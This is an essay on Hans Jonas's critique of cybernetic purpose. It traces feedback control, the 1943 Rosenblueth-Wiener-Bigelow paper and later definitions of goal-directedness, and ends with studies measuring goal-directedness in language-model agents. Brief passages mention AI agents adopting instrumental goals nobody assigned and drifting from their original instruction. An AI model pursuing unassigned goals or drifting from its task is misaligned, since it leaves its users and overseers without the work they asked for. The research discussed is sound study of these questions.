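# Hans Jonas's critique of cybernetic purpose, and whether it holds against goal-directed AI

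## Feedback machines and the dispute about their purposes

In a 1953 essay, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued that machines that steer themselves towards a target, such as a torpedo that homes in on a ship, serve the purposes of the people who build and launch them but have no purposes of their own. He thought only living things could have their own purposes, because only living things need anything.

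Jonas was answering *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. The paper defined purpose by how a thing behaves, so that a homing torpedo and a cat chasing a mouse both count as purposeful in the same sense. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The dispute centers on an engineering technique called negative feedback, and is hard to follow without knowing how that technique works.

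### Negative feedback

Jonas opens his essay with the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. It regulates the engine's speed without an operator. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, letting in less steam and slowing the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink, the valve opens, and the engine speeds up.

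Jonas dates the governor to 1782 and says Watt patented it. His argument doesn't depend on the date, but the historian Otto Mayr gives a different account in *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970). According to Mayr, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton saw a similar regulator on the millstones of a mill in May 1788 and wrote to Watt about it. The two had their first governor on an engine around the end of that year. Watt didn't patent it because he considered it an old device in a new use.

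Negative feedback is control in which the difference between the present state and a set state drives a correction that reduces the difference. The device therefore has to sense what it controls. Mayr gives the example of a windmill without feedback, patented by Edmund Lee in 1745. Its sails tilted out of the wind when it blew too hard, which kept the mill from racing. But the sails responded only to the force of the wind, so if the mill had sped up for some other reason, the mechanism would not have detected it. Thomas Mead's windmill of 1787 did have feedback, because a whirling pendulum measured how fast the stones were turning and adjusted the area of the sails to match. A machine that steers itself by negative feedback, such as a household thermostat or a target-seeking torpedo, is called a servomechanism.

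A small calculation shows what such a loop does over time. Suppose a ship is 8 degrees off its set course and the steering gear makes a correction at regular intervals. Each time, it measures the error *e* and turns the ship back by *k* times *e*, where *k* is the strength of the correction. The error that remains is

*e* − *k*·*e* = (1 − *k*)·*e*

so every step leaves (1 − *k*) times the error before it. With *k* = 0.5 the gear removes half the error each time, and 8 degrees become 4, then 2, then 1. With *k* = 2.5 the gear answers an error of 8 degrees with a turn of 20, which leaves the ship 12 degrees off on the other side. It answers that with a turn of 30 and ends up 18 degrees off on the first side, then 27 on the other. After three corrections the ship is more than three times as far off course as when it started, although every correction was in the right direction. They were only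 too large.

| Strength of correction | Successive errors | Course of the error |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | shrinks steadily |
| *k* = 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | swings from side to side and dies away |
| *k* = 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | swings from side to side and grows |
| *k* = −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | grows steadily |

The last row shows positive feedback, in which the "correction" adds to the error. Its errors are the same size as those in the row above, so a loop that over-corrects badly enough does no better than one that corrects in the wrong direction.

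In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell sorted the disturbances of real governors into these same four kinds. His machines correct continuously and have inertia and friction, so his conditions for stability are more complicated than a limit on one number, but the pattern is the same. He describes a governor, built by Fleeming Jenkin, with adjustable regulating power. As the power increased, the regulation became quicker, until the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. The remedy was damping, for instance with a weight hung in a thick liquid to resist the swings.

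When a feedback machine overshoots its target, the cause is often delay. By the time a correction takes effect, the error it was meant to correct has shrunk, so the machine goes too far. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener gives the example of a ship's steering engine. If the feedback is too abrupt for the delay in the system, the rudder overshoots one way and then further the other way, which engineers call hunting, until the mechanism breaks down.

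### Purpose tremor

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine and in a patient. They imagine a machine built to run into a moving light, which it tracks by the direction and strength of the light it receives. If the machine overshoots when the light moves, a stronger signal from the light turns it back. If it overshoots again, the swings grow and it misses. They then describe a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The patient shows no obvious trouble at rest. But when the patient tries to lift a glass of water from a table and drink, the glass, like the ship in the run with *k* = 2.5, moves in wider and wider swings, and the water spills as it nears the mouth.

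The name "purpose tremor" comes from Wiener's later account of how the comparison arose, not from their paper. He and Bigelow had come to suspect that voluntary movement works by feedback, and they reasoned that feedback in a person should then be able to fail as it does in a machine. They asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disorder in which a patient trying to pick up a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was, called purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum. Wiener counted this as a significant confirmation, and it does have the form of a good test, because the hypothesis led them to ask about a symptom that turned out to be in the textbooks already.

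*Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* (2020) still likens these patients' misjudged reaching to a poorly tuned control system, but its models suggest that they lack prediction. A healthy cerebellum seems to compensate for slow sensory feedback by estimating where the limb will be. In *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) measured reaching in virtual reality. The patients' corrective control lagged about 20 milliseconds behind the comparison group's, and their anticipatory control about 70. Their corrections were also about a quarter weaker than normal, whereas a simple over-correction account predicts that they would be too strong. So the sequence 8, −12, 18, −27 illustrates over-correction in general but does not model the illness.

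### How anti-aircraft guns led to a paper on purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became a regular at a monthly dinner run by Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School. At each dinner, someone read a paper on scientific method and the other guests criticized it thoroughly. Julian Bigelow, an engineer, was Wiener's partner in a wartime project.

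The project aimed to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner who fired at a plane's present position was sure to miss. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison says a shell could take up to 20 seconds to arrive. The gun had to point at where the plane would be, and a pilot under fire does not fly straight. Wiener hoped the path could still be predicted because the pilot's options were limited. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot out or break up the plane, and a person under that strain tends to fall back on training. The predictor therefore extrapolated from statistical regularities in the plane's recent track. It could predict the path a few seconds ahead, which impressed the officials who saw it but was of little use to a gunner. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*,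 says the project was not a success.

The war work led to a way of thinking about people. Wiener could not question the enemy pilot, so he treated pilot and plane together as a closed box and considered only its inputs and outputs. He treated the gunner on his own side the same way. According to Galison, Wiener extended this approach until he was ready to say that intention is nothing more than a certain kind of self-correcting motion. Wiener's own account gives more weight to what voluntary movement is like. A person decides to pick up a pencil without deciding which muscles to contract, and few people could name those muscles. The movement then proceeds so that the remaining distance shrinks at each stage, which requires the nervous system to receive some report of how much is left. The two accounts are compatible, and it is hard to say how much the war work mattered to the conclusion.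 The paper uses a gun and a torpedo as examples but never mentions the predictor.

Purpose was an awkward subject for a scientific paper in 1943. Since the seventeenth century, physicists had explained motion by earlier causes with great success, and Sachs (2022) writes in *Naturalized Teleology* that this put immense pressure on the idea that purposes or values had a legitimate place in science. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology, or explanation by ends, had been discredited chiefly because it was badly defined. People had taken it to imply that a cause could come later than its effect, as if a torpedo's final explosion had steered it to its target. When scientists rejected that idea, they also gave up the study of purpose. Behaviourism, the dominant school in psychology, admitted only observable behaviour as evidence. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that it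 ignored purpose and considered teleology too metaphysical for science.

Feedback explained goal-directed behaviour without requiring a future goal to cause a present action. The torpedo turns in response to a signal that has already arrived from the target, so the cause comes before the effect. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow therefore restricted "teleology" to "purpose controlled by feed-back", pointed out that in this sense it does not conflict with determinism, and built a classification of behaviour around it.

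### Jonas's reply

Before he wrote about cybernetics, Jonas had studied under Martin Heidegger and made his name with work on Gnosticism, a religious movement of late antiquity. He was Jewish and left Germany in 1933. He fought in the British Army's Jewish Brigade during the Second World War, and when it ended he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. By then he had turned to the philosophy of living things. He moved to Canada in 1949 and later taught for two decades at the New School for Social Research in New York. Most readers now know him for *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), a book on ethics and technology.

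Jonas read his essay on cybernetics at the New School on 14 January 1953. *Social Research* printed it that summer, and he reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), his book on the philosophy of biology. It seems to have made little impression on its targets. The media theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff, in an interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, says that she searched archives for signs that the leading cyberneticians had read it and could not prove that any had, although the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy was in contact with Jonas. The essay's influence came half a century later, and Sachs traces it to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela, which brought Jonas's view of life into enactivism, a school that explains mind by the activity through which a living body keeps itself going.

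Jonas leaves the merits of cybernetics as a special science to the specialists, and he concedes that a great deal would follow if it could derive purpose from mechanical premises alone. Descartes had split the world into matter, which obeys mechanical laws, and mind, which has thoughts and purposes. Later materialists extended the mechanical account as far as they could, but in Jonas's judgement they never brought mind under it, so the split remained by default. If the cybernetic derivation worked, it would have closed the split. In a passage that Sachs quotes, Jonas writes that "for the first time since Aristotelianism we would have a unified doctrine". In the essay, he argues against the claim that purpose can be derived this way.

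Jonas's attack depends on a distinction between two kinds of purpose. An extrinsic purpose is one that a thing serves for someone else, such as its maker or user. Telling the time is an extrinsic purpose of a clock, because people are the ones who want to know the time. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the thing itself, as drinking is the purpose of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass. Rosenblueth and colleagues also call some machines "intrinsically purposeful", but they mean that reaching a goal is part of how the machine works. A homing torpedo is built to pursue its target, whereas anyone can fire a gun at random. Jonas could accept this and still ask whose purpose the torpedo is carrying out.

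The question in 1953 was whether a machine that steers itself to a target by negative feedback has that target as its own purpose, or only serves the purpose of the people who built and launched it. For the torpedo, it was clear who those people were and what they had designed. This is less clear for a learned controller, a control system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a designer's explicit instructions. It is even less clear for an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps and is usually built on a language model. The agent gets its task from a user and its dispositions from training. It may also adopt instrumental goals, which nobody gave it and which it pursues only because they help with the task. The question now is whether any of these goals is the system's own, and whether a system that needs nothing could have a goal of its own at all.

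## Defining purpose by outward behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues want to recognize purpose from the outside, without knowing how an object works. They consider only the object's input (any outside event that changes it) and its output (any change it produces in its surroundings). They define "behaviour" as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this definition is too broad to be useful, so they narrow it in four steps.

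### The classification of 1943

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" begins by separating active from passive behaviour. An object behaves actively when it supplies the energy for what it does. It may have stored that energy earlier, but the present input does not directly power the output. A soaring bird counts as passive, because the energy that carries it stays in the air around it.

Next they divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with another object or event, in time or in space. A torpedo that hits a ship has reached such a condition.

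Purposeful behaviour then divides into behaviour with and without feedback. In behaviour with feedback, which they call teleological, signals from the goal keep changing what the object does on the way there. Teleological behaviour is in turn either predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it responds to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it fits one path, the mouse's. A person who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they have to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

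| Division | Example that goes on to the next step | Example that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | a torpedo under its own power | a thrown object |
| Purposeful or random | a torpedo homing on a ship | a roulette wheel |
| With or without feedback | a machine that follows a moving light | a snake's strike at a frog |
| Predictive or not | a cat chasing a mouse | an amoeba |

Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour could be classified in many other ways, and that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature and lumps the rest together. They chose this scheme partly because it applies to both machines and organisms.

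They are just as open about the vagueness of "may be interpreted". They call their definition of purposeful behaviour "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because they find it useful. They appeal to voluntary action to show that it is not arbitrary. As in Wiener's example of the pencil, a person chooses a purpose and not a set of muscle movements, which they consider a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. They add that physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary movement by stimulating the motor areas of the brain, and they think this is because the stimulus triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

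Voluntary action is an odd support for defining purpose by outward behaviour, because people know what they are trying to do without comparing their own inputs and outputs. Rosenblueth and colleagues base the concept of purpose on this awareness, then apply the concept to torpedoes without evidence that torpedoes are aware of anything.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is also unclear about whether purpose requires feedback. It classes some behaviour without feedback as purposeful, yet states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", since some signal from the goal has to direct the behaviour at some time. A snake's strike can satisfy both statements, because the snake sees the frog before striking but then moves too fast to correct the strike by sight. But the paper also mentions a machine set to run into a luminous object although it cannot detect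 light, so no signal from the object ever reaches it. If the machine's behaviour is purposeful, an observer can judge that only by its end point, and Jonas's main objection is about end points.

### Death as the goal of life

Jonas attacks the word "final", which can describe either the condition somebody is aiming at or simply the last one. Rosenblueth and colleagues cannot rely on the first sense, because aiming is what they are trying to define. Jonas argues that "final" can therefore only mean the state in which the motion ends, so every process that ends would have its ending as its goal. Death would be the goal of life, and maximum entropy would be the goal of everything. Maximum entropy is the state in which energy has spread out as far as it can and no further large-scale change takes place.

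A possible reply is that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says only active behaviour can be purposeful, which rules out falling stones and much else in physics. But this doesn't rule out death. A living body runs on its own stores of energy, so its behaviour is active, and when it dies it reaches a definite relation to its surroundings by coming to the same temperature. The entropy case is less clear, because a completely isolated system has no surroundings and so does not "behave" in the paper's sense.

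The same trouble appears in the examples of purposeless things in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". The paper excludes the roulette wheel because people designed it for purposelessness. Yet the ball always comes to rest in a numbered pocket, which is a definite relation in space to another object. The paper also excludes the clock because there is "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives", but a clock that nobody winds runs down and stops. Jonas argues that both exclusions tacitly rely on the designer's purpose. Gamblers want a wheel that favours no number, and owners want a clock that keeps going, so neither the pocket nor the stopped hands look like a goal. Someone who knew nothing about gambling or timekeeping, and watched only the movements, would have no reason to exclude either.

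Jonas concedes that feedback adds something real, as a comparison between a planet and a torpedo shows. The sun's pull constantly bends the planet's path and changes as the planet moves, so the planet's position affects what happens to it next. But the sun acts on the planet by force, whereas the sound of a ship's propellers is far too weak to turn a torpedo. The sound acts as a message, and the torpedo's own motors do the turning. If an engineer crossed two wires, the same sound would steer the torpedo away from the ship, but no such change to a planet could make it fall away from the sun.

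This concession limits the objection from death and entropy. No signals from the final state steer a dying body towards death or a gas towards filling its box. If "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had kept to its statement that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback, its definition would have covered animals and servomechanisms but not every process that comes to an end. Jonas's argument refutes a definition that relies on the "final condition" alone, but he needs a different argument against one that relies on steering by signals, about whose purpose the steering serves.

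### The exchange with Richard Taylor

Some of these complaints were already in print when Jonas gave his lecture. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* never defines "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on the term. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost every process ends in one. For example, a landslide that stops against a wall has reached a definite correlation in space with the wall.

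Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, this time without Bigelow, and Taylor answered them. All three papers appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, opens by quoting an example from the reply, in which a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a driver.

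The difference between the two cars might matter very little to the man on the road, who could predict both in the same way and would have to dodge both. But the example stipulates the purpose at the start, so it doesn't answer Taylor's complaint that an observer couldn't find the purpose in the movements alone. It supports the narrower claim that one analysis can cover both cars once somebody has stated their purpose.

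In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply had cleared up some difficulties. He also accepted their criticism that he had given no account of purpose himself, and supplied one based on desire and belief, neither of which has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about the chair. Taylor still held that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes, since any state that results could be called its goal. He added that the philosopher R. B. Perry had published virtually the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1917, with examples including the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, likewise traces the cybernetic account to earlier behaviourist philosophy and psychology, and argues that it inherited their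 blurred distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose.

The 1943 definition has difficulty with a person who searches a drawer for matches that are not there. Because there are no matches, the search cannot end in a correlation with them or receive signals from them. Israel Scheffler later called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. An account based on belief and desire easily explains the search, since the person wants the matches and believes that they are in the drawer. A defender of a behavioural definition can still say that the person would have stopped searching and picked up the matches if they had been there. Later behavioural definitions also relied on what would happen in other circumstances.

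### Persistence under disturbance

Gerd Sommerhoff in *Analytical Biology* (1950), R. B. Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Ernest Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961) looked at how a thing behaves across a range of circumstances instead of where it ends up on a single occasion. For Sommerhoff, a goal-directed response suits its circumstances and would have been suitably different if they had been different. Braithwaite wrote of plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal by different routes. Nagel stressed that a goal-directed system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise carry it away from its goal.

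These criteria exclude the roulette wheel and the ordinary clock without relying on what their designers wanted. If someone nudges the wheel, the ball lands in a different pocket, and nothing brings it back to the first. If someone moves the clock's hands forward by an hour, they stay an hour ahead. A radio-controlled clock corrects itself by a time signal, and it seems right to count it as goal-directed, like a homing torpedo.

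The repaired definition, however, handles entropy and death no better than the original. A gas in a sealed box reaches equilibrium from any starting arrangement and by countless different routes, and it returns there if someone stirs it. If persistence were enough for purpose, the gas would be a clear example of it. Living things also die by many routes and in almost all circumstances, so by the same test death would be one of their purposes.

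The standard hard case is simpler still. When a small ball sits a short distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl, the slope pushes it back with a force of about

*F* = −(*W*/*R*)·*x*

where *W* is the ball's weight and *R* the radius of the bowl. In a bowl with a radius of 20 centimetres, a ball 2 centimetres from the bottom feels a push of a tenth of its weight, and at 1 centimetre a push of a twentieth. The correction is proportional to the error, as it was in the steering gear that turned a ship back by *k* times its error. With a little friction the ball swings from side to side and settles, like the ship with *k* = 1.5. Someone who saw only a plot of the two errors over time could not say which came from a feedback machine.

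Nagel responded by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other. In a heated room, the temperature and the furnace's output could in principle take any combination of values. If the thermostat is broken, for example, the room can be cold while the furnace is off. But the ball's position determines the push on it. As long as gravity and the bowl stay the same, a ball partway up the side is always pushed back down.

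But a working thermostat also fixes the furnace's output, as long as its wiring stays the same. Whether two variables are independent therefore depends on what one holds constant. It seems natural to say that the wiring could have been different and gravity could not, because the thermostat has one part that senses and another that heats. An observer learns this by looking inside. So Nagel's requirement does exclude the ball, but applying it means giving up the restriction to outward behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues started from.

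### If actions had other effects

An observer can learn more about a thing without looking inside it by experimenting on its surroundings. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be just the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it would not change to fit a wider pipe.

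They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

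and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing right now gives 0.30 and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will start to choose left. It does the opposite of what it did before because its actions have different effects, which is good evidence that it was going right for the sake of the cheese.

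The ball in the bowl fails this test. If someone turns the bowl upside down, the ball rolls off and does not return to the centre by another route. The gas also fails, because its molecules would follow the same rule of motion whatever the consequences of their movements. The thermostat fails too. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. By the same reasoning, a homing torpedo with a reversed rudder would steer away from the ship until it ran out of power.

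| Case | Ends in a definite state | Returns after a disturbance | Adapts if its actions have other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette ball | yes | no | no |
| Gas in a sealed box | yes | yes | no |
| Ball in a bowl | yes | yes | no |
| Homing torpedo | yes | yes | no |
| Mouse that can learn | yes | yes | yes |

This definition is so much stricter than Rosenblueth and colleagues' that it excludes the torpedo, the example they used to introduce purposeful machines. Kenton and colleagues can count such devices as agents only by including whoever or whatever made them in the system. The thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have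 produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is close to what Jonas said about the torpedo and its builders, although they reached it from causal modelling and don't discuss metabolism or need.

Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen after training too, but if the instructions given to a model swap the meanings of "left" and "right", it can often act accordingly without further training. To that extent the model itself adapts, not just the process that trained it. How far it adapts has to be tested by experiment in each case.

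In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues raise a technical objection to Kenton and colleagues' test. The test needs a causal diagram that separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. A modeller can draw essentially the same situation with or without the mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent in only one of the two diagrams.

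MacDermott and colleagues instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A thing is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming that it is trying to bring that outcome about. Random choices score lowest, and choices that are uniquely the best score highest. They also prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome that it cannot affect. Death, in the sense in which Jonas used it, therefore does not count as an animal's goal, because the animal will die eventually however it behaves. It can affect when it dies, and most of what it does delays its death.

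In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) challenge this with a case in which a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so random movement gets it there as well as any other. They say that whether the proof covers this case depends on how one formalizes "affecting" an outcome. In another of their cases there is no cheese. The mouse then scores zero whatever it does, but because zero is also the highest score available, they argue that every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. This objection seems weak, because zero is the score one would want here. The black hole is more troublesome, but a modeller can exclude it by counting only outcomes that the mouse's choices make more or less likely.

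So the later definitions meet Jonas's objection to the "final condition", but they require an observer to supply a list of possible goals and a model of what the system can do.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

AI agents built on language models guide their actions only by messages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe these agents with the concepts of 1940s cybernetics. An agent acts, for instance by running a program, then reads the result, such as an error message, before acting again. Some failures seem to fit the 1943 scheme. An agent may repeat its earlier plan without taking in the result, in effect acting without feedback, like a snake in the middle of a strike. In long tasks, intermediate results can also displace the original instruction, so that the agent drifts towards a different goal.

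An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't really pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means that the model did as well as it could. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's ability would give 18, and the model's towers average 17, it scores 2/3. To find out what full use would give, they tested each model on the parts of the task separately, for example on estimating the height of a single block, and simulated how well it would do if it performed every part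 that well in the whole task.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025 on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. Measurements were typically off by 10% of a block's height, and models could take as many as they needed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, did not, and built a tower that was not the best available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the method will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

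Some of the tests are close to what Braithwaite and Nagel had in mind. In one, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones. In another, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed at a preset height, and the model could give up or rebuild. Except for the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores were also more likely to rebuild. The models ranked fairly similarly across tasks, which is some reason to think the score measures a lasting trait of a model and not just its reaction to one prompt.

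In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model, because they consider behaviour insufficient. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids with walls to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

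They then trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, its map of the walls, the goal and its own position. The maps were rough, with about 70% to 75% of the squares right. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available according to its own map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map, which suggests that the model often misread the grid and then chose moves that suited the misread version.

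That improves on scoring behaviour alone, since a person who walks confidently to the wrong address is also pursuing a goal. But the evidence is limited. Averaged over grid sizes, the real grid predicted the model's moves with about 87% accuracy, slightly better than the decoded map did. With only four possible moves, some mistakes will match the map by chance. Altering the activity at a single layer, at the points the maps were read from, also did not change the model's choices, so the researchers have not shown that the maps guide its actions.

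Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network can reveal its goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. Different networks can do the same task in different ways, so there may be no common pattern to find. However, they examined the raw weights of many networks, while Arghal and colleagues read the activity of one model as it worked, so the failure of the first method is only weak evidence against the second.

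Their better argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or just something yellow. Homing torpedoes raise the same question. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that homed in on the sound of propellers. A torpedo that followed a noisemaker had not malfunctioned. Its behaviour was directed at noise, although the Germans wanted it to hit ships. Experiments can narrow down the possible goals, for example by offering yellow objects that are not cheese or noise that does not come from a ship, but they can only decide between the goals that someone has thought to test.

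Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Their score would be the same whether the model had made that goal its own or was merely carrying out an instruction. A thermostat always does all it can, so it would score 1 on a suitable task, while a bored employee would score lower. Everitt and colleagues point out that people and animals always weigh a task against other goals, such as saving energy, and that models may have picked up competing aims in training, such as keeping their answers short. A score below 1 may therefore mean that a system is pursuing something else, and a tool would be expected to score 1.

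## The torpedo and its pilot: who has the purpose?

A goal-directedness score measures how firmly a system heads for a goal but doesn't identify whose goal it is. Jonas addresses that question with a thought experiment in which a human pilot sits in a torpedo, watches an enemy ship and steers until the torpedo hits it. An engineer then replaces the pilot with a device that picks up signals from the ship and steers in the same way. The two torpedoes behave alike, but Jonas argues that only the piloted one contains anything that has the purpose of hitting the ship.

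His text is continuous prose. Divided into steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each part of the torpedo only runs down its own energy difference, so no part aims at the ship.
2. If the torpedo has a purpose, the purpose must therefore belong to the torpedo as a whole.
3. A whole can have purposes only if it has an identity of its own.
4. A torpedo with a pilot is not one purposive being, because the pilot can walk away and take the purpose along.
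5. Replacing the pilot with a link that has no purpose cannot spread purpose over the rest of the torpedo.
6. So the automatic torpedo has no purpose, and only behaves as if it had one.

Jonas gives reasons for most of this, but on where the purpose lies he also appeals to what "any sane person" would say. The appeal is reasonable for the piloted torpedo, since hardly anyone thinks that a torpedo gains a purpose of its own when a pilot gets in. It is much weaker for the automatic torpedo, because some sane people have thought that it does have a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called it "intrinsically purposeful".

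### No part aims at the ship

A simple acoustic torpedo could work with two underwater microphones, one on each side. Each turns sound into a small voltage. An amplifier compares the voltages, and a relay lets current flow from the battery to the rudder motor, which turns the torpedo towards the louder side. A technician in a workshop can make the rudder swing by tapping one microphone, with no ship nearby. The battery discharges as current flows from high voltage to low, and nothing in any of the parts refers to a ship. If a part had an end, it would be something like a flat battery. As Sachs reads the passage, Jonas adds that the device in the pilot's seat resists the growth of entropy no better than the other parts do.

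Defenders of cybernetics can accept this. *The Engineering of Purpose* examines the common remark that the valve in a toilet tank "turns itself off". The open valve lets in water, the water lifts the float, and the rising float closes the valve. The valve closes itself only in the sense that its opening leads to its closing through these steps. So the tendency to keep the water at one level belongs to the loop, not to the float.

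The same holds for a brain. A nerve impulse consists mostly of sodium and potassium ions moving down differences in concentration and voltage across the cell's membrane, and no single neuron in a thirsty person aims at the glass of water. Unlike a battery, a neuron uses energy from food to pump the ions back. Jonas would say that, as a living cell, it has an interest in its own survival, but that is different from an interest in the glass.

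Jonas allows that a whole may have what its parts lack, so he isn't arguing that the torpedo has no purpose just because its parts have none. The neurons would be a counterexample to that argument. He goes on to ask what sort of whole could have a purpose. Still, the comparison shows that his remarks about energy count no more against the torpedo than against the pilot's brain, so the rest of his argument has to show how the two differ.

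### What gives a whole its own identity

A torpedo has a hull and a serial number, so in an everyday sense it is one thing, and it remains the same thing because its steel lasts. Jonas requires more of an individual. An organism remains the same individual while the matter in it changes, and it does so through its own metabolism, the continuous exchange of matter and energy by which it rebuilds itself.

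Later theorists have tried to state the difference more exactly. Sachs draws on the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who hold that each part of an organism depends on other parts and also makes other parts possible. A cell's membrane, for instance, holds together the chemicals that build the membrane. A candle flame partly fits this description, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to bring about the wider conditions it burns in. A torpedo's battery drives its motor, but the motor does not make batteries, and the hull does not repair the microphones. Sachs thinks this account does in causal terms what Jonas believed no mechanistic science could do. If so, Jonas was wrong about the limits of science, but the account strengthens his distinction between organisms and torpedoes.

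A further question is whether only something that holds itself together in this way can have purposes. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) adopts a definition from 2009 on which an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings and regulate its dealings with them by norms that come from what it needs to stay viable. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) gives a reason for the first requirement. If an outside agent has to draw the line between a system and its environment, then something has to draw the line around that agent too, and so on without end. This is a good reason to think that, if there are any agents, some must mark themselves off without help, but it doesn't follow that all of them must. The regress stops as soon as it reaches a person, such as one of the people who built the torpedo.

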